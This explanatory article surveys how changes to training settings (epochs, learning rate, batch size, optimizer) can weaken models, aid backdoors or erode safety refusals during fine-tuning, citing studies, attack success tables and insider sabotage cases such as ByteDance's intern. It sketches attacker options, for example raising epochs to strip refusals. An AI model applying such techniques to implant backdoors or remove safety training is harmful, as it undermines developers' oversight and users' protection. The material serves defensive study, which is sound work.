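# Tampering with training settings to implant unwanted behaviour in a model

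## Training settings, and who can tamper with them

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights step by step until the model's outputs match a collection of examples, the training data. Someone has to choose how many times the program runs through the data, in what order it uses the examples, what rule it uses to adjust the weights, and how far it moves them at each step. These choices and the code that carries them out make up the training regimen, which is everything that determines a training run except the dataset and the model's architecture (the layout of its layers and connections).

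Tampering with training settings means changing the regimen so that the finished model does something its owner does not want, or so that training fails. In a better-known kind of sabotage, the attacker slips altered examples into the dataset. Someone who tampers with the settings leaves the dataset alone, so an owner who checks every file in it will find nothing wrong.

The evidence for these attacks varies in quality. Some researchers have built such an attack and measured how well it works. Many other experiments involve no attacker and show only that a setting, such as the learning rate, changes how a model behaves. It may be reasonable to infer from such a result that an attacker could exploit the setting, but this remains an inference until somebody tests it.

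### What happens in a training run

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a review of threats to AI systems written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, uses traffic signs as an example. The same example can illustrate a training run. The data are photographs of signs, each labelled with the correct answer. The model guesses which sign a photograph shows, and a loss function measures how wrong the guess is, giving a number close to zero for a confident correct answer and a large number for a confident wrong one. Training is a search for weights that make the average loss small.

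The search relies on the gradient. For every weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Moving each weight a short way in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset for each small move would take too long, so the program uses a small group of examples, a batch, and makes one update per batch. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD:

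w_new = w_old − η · g, where g = (1/b) · Σ ∇ℓ(w_old; x_i, y_i)

Here w stands for the weights, b is the number of examples in the batch, x_i and y_i are a photograph and its label, ℓ is the loss on that example, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of that loss. The sum runs over the batch, and η is the learning rate, which scales each update. If a weight is 2, its gradient is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight moves to 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. With a learning rate of 1, it would move to −1, perhaps far past the point where the loss was lowest.

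An epoch is one pass through the training dataset. With 50,000 photographs and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 updates, and a run of ten epochs takes 5,000.

SGD is one learning rule, a procedure for turning gradients or other signals into weight updates. Learning rules that use gradients are usually called optimizers. Another common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. As a result, a weight with small but steady gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients.

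Developers also add devices that steer training towards some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The general name is regularisation. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which changes the formula to

w_new = (1 − ηλ) · w_old − η · g

where λ sets the strength of the shrinking. In the example above, λ = 0.01 would move the weight to 1.698 instead of 1.7. That is a tiny difference, but it recurs at every one of the 5,000 updates. Dropout works differently: at each update the program switches off a random share of the network's internal units and trains what is left, so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them.

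A training run uses random numbers to set the starting weights, shuffle the examples before each epoch, and pick the units that dropout switches off. A computer produces these numbers with a fixed formula from a starting value, the random seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Whoever chooses the seed or replaces the formula therefore determines in advance many choices that look random.

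The number of epochs, the learning rate, λ and the dropout share are hyperparameters, which are settings that someone chooses before training rather than values learned from the data. Developers change them often. Berghoff and colleagues describe how a developer ordinarily cancels a training session that has stopped improving and starts another, either from new random starting conditions or with settings adjusted by hand. A changed learning rate in a project's history is therefore not a sign of tampering.

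The training regimen can affect the finished model even when the data are the same, because the loss only constrains the model's answers on the training examples, which are a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. LeNet-5, an old and very small network for reading handwritten digits, has about 60,000 weights and takes in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Berghoff and colleagues calculate that it has 2^6272 possible inputs. Many different sets of weights can give the same answers on the training examples and different answers elsewhere. The regimen determines which of these sets a run produces, so someone who controls the regimen has some influence over the result. Only experiments on each setting can show how much.

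### Backdoors, and attacks that spoil training

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a network that reads ordinary stop signs correctly but reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. They also describe a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. Attackers usually build a backdoor by adding the trigger to some of the training images and giving those images the label they want.

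Ordinary testing is poor at finding a backdoor, because natural photographs almost never contain the trigger and accuracy on them hardly suffers. Researchers therefore report both accuracy on normal inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wants. If the model classifies 930 out of 1,000 stop signs with a sticky note as speed limit signs, the attack success rate is 93%.

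Backdoors belong to a wider family of targeted attacks, which change a model's behaviour on chosen inputs or classes and leave the rest largely intact. A targeted attack doesn't need a trigger, so making a model misread every stop sign, with or without a sticky note, would also count. An availability attack slows or ruins training as a whole, leaving the owner with a bad model or none. Berghoff and colleagues also class an attack that merely lowers accuracy on stop signs as an availability attack. They point out that a general loss of accuracy shows up in testing, whereas damage to one class can get lost in the average. If stop signs make up 2% of the test images and the model gets all of them wrong, its overall accuracy falls by at most two percentage points.

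A learning rate is a single number and contains no information about a trigger, such as a yellow sticky note. Changing it can make a model worse, overall or on some classes more than others, but it is hard to see how the change alone could tie a trigger the attacker chose to an answer the attacker chose when nothing in the data links the two. To do that, the attacker has to get information about the trigger into the training run. Parts of the regimen with more room for it include the order of the examples, the choice of units that dropout switches off, and the code that computes the loss, and researchers have attacked models through all three. What an attacker can do therefore depends greatly on which settings they can change, and evidence about one setting does not carry over to another.

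### What falls inside the subject

Tampering with training settings differs from related kinds of sabotage in two ways. First, the stored data stay unchanged, which excludes data poisoning, where the attacker alters or adds stored examples. Second, nobody edits the weights after training, which also excludes what Berghoff and colleagues call trojaning, where someone trains a finished model further on specially crafted data.

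One case falls between data poisoning and tampering with training settings. Suppose the photographs on disk are clean, but each time the training code loads a batch, it copies a few of them in memory, paints a yellow square on the copies, changes their labels and adds them to the loss. The altered examples are never saved as files. One could fairly call this data poisoning, since the gradients come from poisoned examples and the finished model may be no different from one trained on a poisoned dataset.

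There are better reasons to count changing the data in memory as tampering with the regimen than as tampering with the data. The attacker needs access to the code but not to the stored data. An auditor who compares every stored file with a trusted copy will correctly pass the dataset. Legitimate training code also routinely crops, rotates or brightens images as it loads them, to get more variety out of the same data, and this isn't considered a change to the dataset. Malicious changes to training code that leave the stored data unchanged are called code poisoning, which includes the in-memory case.

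### Who has the access

In a 2020 review, Berghoff and colleagues listed changing hyperparameters among the things an attacker might do during training, along with adding poisoned data and changing the weights directly. The entry is half a sentence long and reports no experiment, so it shows only that the threat was recognised. They add that attacks in this phase assume "a rather powerful attacker" with full access to the developer's IT infrastructure. That assumption seems too strong for some settings, as the discussion below of who might be able to interfere will show.

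A company that trains models for others in the cloud has the most complete access. The customer provides the data and a description of the job, and gets back the trained weights. The company controls everything in between, including the seed and the log of the run's settings. Berghoff and colleagues say this arrangement makes attacks on training more likely, and that developers often choose it because they lack the computing power or expertise to train the model themselves. An outsider who breaks into the cloud account gains much of the same control.

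Suppliers of software libraries are further removed from the training run. Developers almost always take their optimizer from a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, and Berghoff and colleagues warn that a framework may contain bugs or backdoors (in the older sense of a hidden way into a program). A malicious supplier could reach a very large number of training runs at once, but would usually not know the data or purpose of each run, which makes it difficult to target a particular behaviour. If the framework is public, many people could also read the code.

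An insider knows exactly what the model is for and has a legitimate reason to touch the code. Insiders can also keep their access after they no longer need it. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes an engineer in Beijing whose department had moved to another group of servers and told staff that their rights on the old ones would end. In September 2024 his old login still worked. He deleted 89 terabytes of another department's files, and the command ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed and stopped it. Training halted, and in March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. He destroyed stored data rather than changing training settings, but an old login like his would work just as well for changing a setting.

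The least access that allows tampering is permission to edit a configuration file, the short text file from which many training programs read their hyperparameters. A person with only that permission cannot rewrite the loss or alter the training images. They can change a value from 0.001 to 0.01, and the result will look like a colleague's experiment or a typo. The assumption that an attacker has full access to the infrastructure overlooks this case, in which the attacker has the least control over what the finished model will do.

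The main reason to doubt this threat is that an attacker with wide access has easier options, such as altering the data or swapping the finished weights. Berghoff and colleagues themselves observe that a reasonable attacker will probably take the easier way to the same goal. Tampering with the settings therefore makes sense only if the easier ways are blocked or watched, and it becomes more attractive as owners guard their data and weights better. For example, an owner may check the dataset against signed copies before and after a run and test the finished model closely, while nobody looks at the settings.

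Most of the protections that Berghoff and colleagues name come from ordinary IT security. For the training phase, they ask for comprehensive logging and documentation, checks on the reliability of staff, and integrity protection so that nobody can alter intermediate results unnoticed. They also propose hash functions (which compute a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does) and digital signatures for the whole chain from data collection to finished model. The signed record could include the hyperparameters, the random seeds, the intermediate results, and developers' comments justifying each step.

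A signed log of the training settings would catch someone who edits a configuration file after the developers have signed it. It does much less against a dishonest cloud trainer, because the trainer writes the log, and a signature shows only who signed it and that it has not changed since. Someone has to check the computation itself to find out whether the run used the logged settings.

### The ByteDance case

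People often cite a 2024 incident as a real example of sabotaged training, but reports of it mix what the company confirmed with what it alleged and what people online guessed or made up.

In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had injected code and altered parameters on a group of the company's processors, causing up to $10 million in damage. Other posts claimed that he had sat in meetings about the problem and pretended to know nothing. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reports these claims as allegations, although the headline presents the $10 million as a fact. An anonymous commenter quoted in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model* added that the malicious code had wrecked several months of research, but neither this nor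 the other claims have been substantiated.

ByteDance confirmed that in August 2024 it had dismissed an intern who, it said, had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. The company denied that the interference had affected its commercial projects, its online business or its large models. It called claims of 8,000 processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", which leaves the size of the loss unclear.

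The lawsuit that followed in November 2024 gives a better idea of the size of the loss. TechNode reports that ByteDance asked a court in Beijing's Haidian district for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses, and a public apology. The company alleged that the intern, surnamed Tian, had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* describes an internal notice, according to which this wasted a significant amount of resources. Reports differ on the target. Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* describes an attack on infrastructure for training large language models, which is hard to reconcile with the company's denial that its large models were involved.

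Tian disputed the charge at the time. According to people at the company cited by 廖 (2024) in *字節跳動提告前實習生「竄改代碼」！索賠3638萬元並公開道歉*, he said another intern had done it and went to the police to complain of slander.

A court has since ruled against Tian in a civil suit that ByteDance brought. It ordered him to forfeit all his wages and pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of the damages that ByteDance had sought in 2024. 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026) relays these details from an October 2026 report by Bloomberg, whose reporters had seen the ruling. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* gives the same figures from the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation. Neither article gives the date of the ruling or the court's findings about the code.

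Tian, who now runs a start-up, told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He conceded that this was wrong and called it a "vigilante act".

Whether this case counts as tampering with training settings depends on which version is true. If Tian only stopped a colleague's program, he took away the machine it ran on but changed no settings. If he rewrote training code, as the company alleges, the case does count, as an availability attack by an insider. Altered parameters, the detail closest to tampering with hyperparameters, appear only in the rumours. In every version the harm is disrupted training and wasted computing time. No report describes a finished model that had a trigger or misbehaved on chosen inputs, so the case is not evidence of a backdoor.

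## Number of epochs, learning rate and batch size

The number of epochs, the learning rate and the batch size are usually set in the same configuration file, and their effects interact. Doubling the number of epochs while halving the learning rate can produce nearly the same model, so an owner who checks only one of these settings may miss a change to another.

### What a model learns first

Linear regression is simple enough to show exactly how the stopping time affects what a model learns. The model multiplies each feature of an input, x_i, by a weight, w_i, and adds up the results. Training lowers half the average squared error, starting from weights of zero and using the whole dataset for every step. If the features are uncorrelated, meaning that the product of any two of them averages to zero, the gradient for each weight is λ_i(w_i − w_i*). Here w_i* is the weight that fits the data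 best, and λ_i is the average of x_i² over the dataset. (It has nothing to do with the λ that sets the strength of weight decay.) One step of gradient descent is then

w_i,new = w_i − ηλ_i(w_i − w_i*)

The gap between the weight and its best value shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ_i at every step. At the start the gap is the whole of w_i*, so after t steps the model has learned this share of it:

share learned = 1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^t

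When features are correlated, the same formula holds for certain combinations of them, and the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix of average products.

A model might train at a learning rate of 0.1 on two features of traffic-sign photographs. The first is +1 if the sign is mostly red and −1 if not, so its average square is 1. The second is 1 if snow covers part of the sign, which happens in one photograph in a hundred, and 0 otherwise, so its average square is 0.01. After 50 steps the model has learned 1 − 0.9^50 = 99.5% of the weight for colour, but only 1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9% of the weight for snow. After 5,000 steps it has learned 99.3% of the snow weight.

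A model trained for only 50 steps does well on ordinary signs but has barely adjusted to snowy ones. As with the misread stop signs, errors on so few photographs would barely affect its overall accuracy. This suggests that someone could damage a model's handling of rare cases by stopping training early, and the change would look like an attempt to save computing time. They would have little control over which rare cases were affected, though, because every rare feature is learned slowly in the same way.

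An attacker can do the same damage by lowering the learning rate instead of shortening the run. When ηλ_i is small, (1 − ηλ_i)^t is close to e^(−ηλ_i·t), so the result depends on the product of the learning rate and the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the full 5,000 steps, the model learns 99.3% of the weight for colour and 4.9% of the weight for snow, almost exactly what it learned in 50 steps at 0.1. A rate that is too high makes training fail altogether. At 2.1, the factor for colour is 1 − 2.1 = −1.1, and after 50 steps the gap is 117 times as large as at the start. That would be an availability attack, but anyone watching the loss would see it climb.

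Neural networks are not linear, and their features change as they train, so the formula is only a rough guide. Experiments show that training settings can harm performance more on rare cases. In *Mithridates*, a study of how settings affect backdoors, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) removed 90% of the cat pictures, leaving 500, from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They looked for settings under which a model learns less from small subsets of its data, and those settings lowered accuracy on cats. The search varied many settings at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate, let alone the number of epochs.

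### Too many epochs

The same formula shows roughly what happens when training goes on too long. Suppose a scratch appears in only one of 50,000 photographs. Its λ_i is 1/50,000, or 0.00002, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the model has learned about 1% of the scratch's weight after 5,000 steps and 63% after 500,000. By then it has begun to memorise that photograph, along with any mistake in its label. Small datasets are much easier to memorise. In a dataset of only 100 photographs, a scratch in one of them has a λ_i of 0.01, the same as the snow, so 5,000 steps are enough to learn it.

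Memorisation can leak training data. A model may reproduce a memorised record when given its beginning, or its confidence on that record may be so much higher than on similar ones that an outsider can tell the record was in the training set. Someone who wanted to extract private data from a model might therefore raise the number of epochs beforehand, though this is again an inference. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that longer training can raise accuracy considerably while also causing memorisation, so an owner who judges a run by its accuracy might welcome the extra epochs.

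### How fine-tuning wears away safety training

Developers who need a language model for a particular job usually take a finished model and train it further on a smaller dataset, which is called fine-tuning. Most finished models have already been trained to decline harmful requests, and fine-tuning can undo some of this safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

Qi and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2023. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qi's team broke the safety training of a GPT model by training it on ten harmful examples for five epochs, for less than $0.20.

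Zhang and colleagues measured how the loss of refusals grows with the number of epochs. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on 100 harmful requests with answers and, separately, on two benign datasets, one of school mathematics problems and the other of database queries. They then tested each model on a standard set of harmful requests. The attack success rate here is the share of those requests that the model did not refuse. The attack involves no trigger.

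| Fine-tuning data | Model | Before | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Harmful | Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Benign: mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Benign: mathematics | Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 42.0% |
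| Benign: mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 14.5% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| Benign: code | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Benign: code | Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 62.4% |
| Benign: code | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 27.0% | 39.4% | 52.8% |

Harmful data does nearly all its damage by the fifth epoch, but with benign data, further epochs matter a great deal. Going from 5 epochs to 20 on code raises Mistral's rate from 34.5% to 62.4%, and the rate rises at every step in every benign row. Small differences shouldn't carry much weight, because the paper gives Qwen's rate after five epochs on code as 27.0% in one place and 21.8% in another.

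Epochs are also a poor unit for comparing datasets, because a larger dataset gives more updates per epoch. Zhang and colleagues report a batch size of 64 for their main experiments. If they also used it here, five epochs came to about 10 updates on the harmful data, nearly 600 on the mathematics and around 5,000 or more on the code. The harmful data would then have done more damage in about 10 updates than the code did in thousands. The larger number of updates on code may explain part of the difference between mathematics and code.

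Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who uploads data to a fine-tuning service and cannot touch the training procedure, so these experiments do not demonstrate an attack on the settings. But an insider could get from the 5-epoch result to the 20-epoch result by changing only the number of epochs, without altering the code dataset. The model would probably also get better at its job, since task performance generally rose with more epochs. An owner would notice a jump of that size by repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning, but not by relying on tests of the original model. Researchers have also used deliberate overfitting to remove refusals from language models.

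A short calculation helps to explain the pattern. Let g_task be the gradient of the loss on the new data and g_safety the gradient of a loss that measures how well the model still declines harmful requests. An update with plain gradient descent moves the weights by −η·g_task, and to a first approximation the safety loss changes by

change in safety loss ≈ −η · ⟨g_safety, g_task⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. When it is negative, every update makes the model a little less safe. Zhang and colleagues tracked the angle between the gradients while they fine-tuned the Llama model. The gradients were strongly opposed for harmful data. For mathematics and code, the inner product fluctuated around zero and was often negative, which fits the slow decline in the benign rows.

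In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) call the same loss catastrophic forgetting, the long-known tendency of neural networks to lose an earlier skill while learning a new one. They treat safety as the first task and the user's data as the second. Methods designed to reduce forgetting gave lower attack success rates than ordinary fine-tuning, on both benign and poisoned data. This is compatible with the gradient explanation, since conflicting updates are one way a network forgets.

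More epochs also weaken defences. Zhang and colleagues tested four methods of protecting safety training during fine-tuning, such as adding safety examples. With the best of them, DeepAlign, the Llama model's attack success rate was 4.6% after five epochs on harmful data and 26.4% after twenty. An owner who tests a defence at five epochs might find it adequate, then lose much of the protection if someone later raises the number.

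### Learning rate and batch size in fine-tuning

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at the other two settings in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. Their main experiment was an attack through data selection. They picked 100 harmless examples that had an unusually strong effect on the model's weights, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them, and had GPT-4 score the model's answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 (very safe) to 5 (very harmful). The average score rose from 1.18 before fine-tuning to 3.71 with 100 examples selected from the Dolly dataset, but only to 1.21 with 100 random ones.

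With selected examples, harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005. Guan and colleagues suggest that a lower rate could be a simple and effective protection. But their curves come from examples chosen to break safety, and don't show that a high learning rate would have the same effect with the random examples.

The results for batch size are harder to interpret. When the model trained on the 100 selected examples alone, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20, within a tested range of 2 to 40. When the selected examples made up 1% of a larger benign dataset, smaller batches clearly led to more harmfulness. At a fixed learning rate η, smaller batches should generally be more harmful, because each example in a batch of b contributes η/b times its gradient once per epoch, so halving the batch size roughly doubles each example's influence. That agrees with the result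 for the mixed dataset but not with the peak, which Guan and colleagues don't explain. They warn that people with little computing power, who have to use small batches, may be at greater risk.

A high learning rate can also reduce harmful behaviour. In another experiment they first trained on the 100 selected examples and then on 2,000 ordinary medical questions and answers. The harmfulness score ended at 3.39 with a learning rate of 0.000005 in the later training, and at 2.78 with 0.00002. Without the selected examples it was 1.31. The later training weakened the harmful behaviour much as ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety. An attacker who had already implanted something would therefore probably want a low learning rate in any training that followed, although a low rate is usually the safer choice for a model with nothing implanted.

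### Whether careful settings prevent the loss

The calculation above gives some reason to doubt that a low learning rate and few epochs preserve safety without making the model learn less of the task. If they did, much of the danger in fine-tuning would come from careless choices. The approximation leaves out a second term, which comes from the curvature of the safety loss and grows with the square of the learning rate. Replacing one update with ten updates of a tenth the size cuts this second term to about a tenth, because 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The first term stays about the same, since ten small steps in a direction that harms safety go as far as one large step. A lower rate with more steps can therefore remove the harm from overly large steps, but not the harm from a real conflict between the task and safety. Lowering the rate without adding steps reduces both harms, but the model also learns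 less of the task.

*DataRx* (2026) compares learning rates for fine-tuning on specific tasks and finds that higher rates generally give better accuracy, so lowering the rate to preserve safety usually reduces accuracy. Mistral, which had the weakest safety training of the models compared, became much less safe even at a rate of 0.00002. The paper suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk because they combined low rates with models that already had strong safety training.

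*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how much capability a developer can gain without losing safety under two common fine-tuning strategies. The limits depend on factors such as how similar the datasets are, which adjusting the learning rate cannot change.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, disagree that the trade-off is fundamental and blame training objectives that treat every example alike. Their method holds the model closer to its original behaviour whenever a batch looks risky. Ordinary fine-tuning for 20 epochs on 300 harmful examples brought the attack success rate to about 97% in five models, and their method kept it between 2% and 9%. Benign data give a better test of the trade-off, because an owner loses nothing if the model fails to learn a harmful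 task. Zhang and colleagues remove from each update the part that conflicts with safety. With their method, after five epochs of training on mathematics, the Llama model's attack success rate was 0% instead of 7.6%, and its accuracy was 84.7% instead of 84.9%.

Both methods change the loss function or the update itself. They make it plausible that developers can avoid most of the loss of safety, but they are not evidence that choosing the learning rate and number of epochs carefully is enough. On present evidence, careful choices reduce the loss of safety, and they help least with models whose safety training was weak.

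Defences that rely on training settings also give an attacker something to tamper with. *AsFT* (2025) tests two defences that add safety data to fine-tuning and reports that they work well only within a narrow range of learning rates. Outside that range, harmfulness rises rapidly. If someone moved the learning rate out of the range, the safety examples would still be in the dataset and every file would pass inspection, but the defence would no longer work. Nobody has tested this as an attack, though the experiment already includes the change an attacker would make.

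### Settings that help someone who poisons the data

Tampering with the settings could also help a second person who has no access to the training run but slips poisoned examples into data that the owner collects from the public. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied how much the settings matter in such a case, but from the defender's side, assuming that the training itself is in trusted hands and only the data are at risk.

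Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measure resistance to backdoors by the share of the dataset that an attacker has to poison. The attack success rate climbs steeply between a share too small to implant a backdoor and one that almost always implants it, and the resistance point is roughly the share at which the rate is halfway up. Since an owner can't know which trigger an attacker will use, they measure this point with one that is especially easy to learn, an artificial pattern that covers 5% of the input. Realistic triggers are smaller or more complicated, so they need more poisoned data.

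With settings chosen only for accuracy, a CIFAR-10 model had a resistance point of 0.006%, or three pictures out of 50,000. The researchers then searched for settings that gave both good accuracy and high resistance, varying the learning rate, batch size, optimizer, weight decay and several ways of adding noise. The new settings raised the resistance point to 0.032%, or 16 pictures, and lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 86.5%. Across five datasets of images and text, resistance rose by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3 and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points.

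Against four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10, the resistant settings raised resistance by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. A backdoor triggered by a single dot needed about 97 poisoned pictures under the ordinary settings and about 294 under the resistant ones. Raising resistance about ninefold lowered accuracy by nearly 15 points, and raising it a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42 points.

The earlier formula suggests why resistance and accuracy on rare cases conflict. A trigger that appears in a few poisoned pictures is a rare feature, and settings that keep a model from learning rare features also keep it from learning about the few remaining cats. The formula also suggests why large triggers need less poison. A pattern spread over many pixels has a larger total size, which raises its λ_i even if few pictures contain it.

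An attacker could presumably reverse the search to find accurate settings with the lowest resistance. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not try this, so it is unknown how much resistance could be removed. The easy trigger needs only three pictures under ordinary settings, which leaves little resistance to remove. A single-dot trigger leaves more. An insider may not need a search, because settings chosen purely for accuracy were less resistant in every comparison. They could argue, as many honest engineers would, against giving up three points of accuracy for protection from an attack that may never come.

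### Honest and malicious participants in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. A central server sends the current weights to chosen participants, each trains on its own data for a few epochs, and the server averages their changes. The server normally sets the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for everyone, but malicious participants can ignore these settings and also poison their own data.

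Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, varied the settings of both sides. They describe the shared model with a simple formula. If a share α of the participants is malicious, one round of training gives

w_new = w_old − (1 − α) · η_h · g_h − α · η_m · g_m

where h marks the honest participants and m the malicious ones. Suppose the two gradients are equally large and point in opposite directions. The malicious side then wins if α·η_m is larger than (1 − α)·η_h. With 10% malicious participants and a learning rate of 0.1 on both sides, the honest pull is 0.09 and the malicious pull 0.01. If someone lowers the honest rate to 0.01, the honest pull drops to 0.009 and the malicious participants come out slightly ahead without having changed anything.

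Lachnit and Karame trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of them malicious, and ran four published backdoor attacks. Raising the honest participants' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the attackers' highest success rate by 4 percentage points for one attack and by 32 to 52 for the others. Raising the number of epochs that honest participants train in each round from 2 to 20 lowered it by 13 to 62 points. Smaller honest batches lowered it by 4 to 67 points for three of the attacks. For the fourth, training broke down under some combinations of settings, which makes the figures hard to compare. Weight decay mainly affected how long a backdoor survived after the attack ended.

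More epochs made the backdoor weaker here, whereas Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expect longer training to help it. The difference probably comes from where the poisoned examples are. When one party trains on a dataset that contains them, every extra epoch repeats them too. Honest participants in federated learning have no poisoned examples, so their extra epochs only add training on clean data. Advice about the number of epochs therefore doesn't carry over between single-party training and federated learning.

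One comparison comes close to showing the effect of a harmful choice of settings. In the original tests of the A3FL attack, the honest participants' learning rate dropped to 0.002 just as the attack began. Lachnit and Karame repeated the attack with that rate held at 0.02. After the attack ended, its success rate was about 42% lower than in the original setup and stayed above one half for up to 79% less time, although the model's ordinary accuracy also fell. Nothing suggests that A3FL's designers meant the low rate as part of the attack. A dishonest server operator could choose a low rate to help an attack, but this is an inference, because Lachnit and Karame assume an honest server.

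Malicious participants adjust their own settings in these experiments, so this attack has been demonstrated. When the honest side used a learning rate of 0.1, doubling the malicious rate to 0.2 raised the success rate of one backdoor by about 11 percentage points. Lachnit and Karame also reduced the attack success rate of A3FL by up to 20.9 points by choosing the honest side's settings well, with no other defence, though this lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.9 points.

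In another experiment, each participant picked its own settings at random. In four of six tests, the model never reached 25% accuracy. The tests included a backdoor attack, so the mismatched settings may not be the only cause, but someone who could send different settings to different participants might be able to ruin the whole training run.

### Whether these numbers can implant a trigger

None of these studies implants a triggered backdoor by changing only the number of epochs, the learning rate or the batch size, and there does not seem to be a published example of this. In every study where a backdoor appears, the training data also included examples containing the trigger.

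An attacker might try to get round this by training many models with different settings and keeping any that has a useful flaw. With 20 possible values for each of the three numbers, there are 8,000 combinations. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed 8 to 10 minutes to train one CIFAR-10 model, so trying them all would take a single processor about 50 days, and the search would be wildly impractical for a large language model. It might well turn up a model that misclassifies one particular picture, but is much less likely to find one that misclassifies every picture with a chosen mark, unless the data already connect that mark to the wrong answer.

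Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mention natural backdoors, which arise when an object often appears in pictures of one class. Adding a tennis ball or a pair of antlers to another picture can then be enough to change the model's answer. Someone who controlled the settings could look for values that make a model depend more heavily on such an object, without poisoning the data. They would be limited to triggers already in the dataset, and no experiment described here has tried this.

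## The learning rule

Someone who controls the training run can also replace the learning rule, for example by using Adam instead of SGD. Even if both resulting models fit the training data perfectly, they may give different outputs on other inputs.

### Two rules and one training example

A linear model with two weights and one training example can show this. The input is x = (2, 1) and the correct output is 1. The model outputs 2w_1 + w_2, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit the example exactly, namely all those with 2w_1 + w_2 = 1. The learning rule determines which pair training reaches.

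If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is (output − 1) · x, which is always a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent from zero can only move along that direction. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes the weights to (0.2, 0.1), where the output is 0.5, and the second takes them to (0.3, 0.15), where it is 0.75. The weights approach (0.4, 0.2).

A different rule uses only the sign of each gradient component and moves every weight by the same amount. Both components are negative here, so both weights rise. With steps of 1/30, they reach (1/3, 1/3) after ten steps, and the output is 1.

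On a new input, (1, −1.5), the first model outputs 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the second outputs 1/3 − 0.5 ≈ −0.17. If a positive output means "stop sign" and a negative output means "something else", the two models make opposite decisions, although neither makes an error on the training data.

Adam often acts much like the sign rule. When the gradient is steady, Adam's ratio of running averages is close to +1 or −1, whatever the gradient's size.

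### Which solution each rule reaches

Gradient descent found the exact solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, √(w_1² + w_2²), which is 0.447 for its weights and 0.471 for the sign rule's. The sign rule found the exact solution with the smallest maximum norm, the largest absolute weight, which is 0.333 for its weights and 0.4 for gradient descent's.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, worked out when such results hold. For gradient descent, the result holds for any linear model trained with squared error and more weights than examples, if training starts from zero and reaches an exact fit. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights stay in the space those inputs span, which contains only one exact solution. The learning rate, batch size and momentum (carrying over part of the previous update)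 therefore do not affect where training ends, unless it stops before reaching that solution.

The sign rule has no such guarantee for squared error. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with two training points and three weights, using another rule built on a non-Euclidean norm. The final weights depend on the learning rate, and even with extremely small steps they are not the solution with the smallest norm. The example above with a single training point is a special case.

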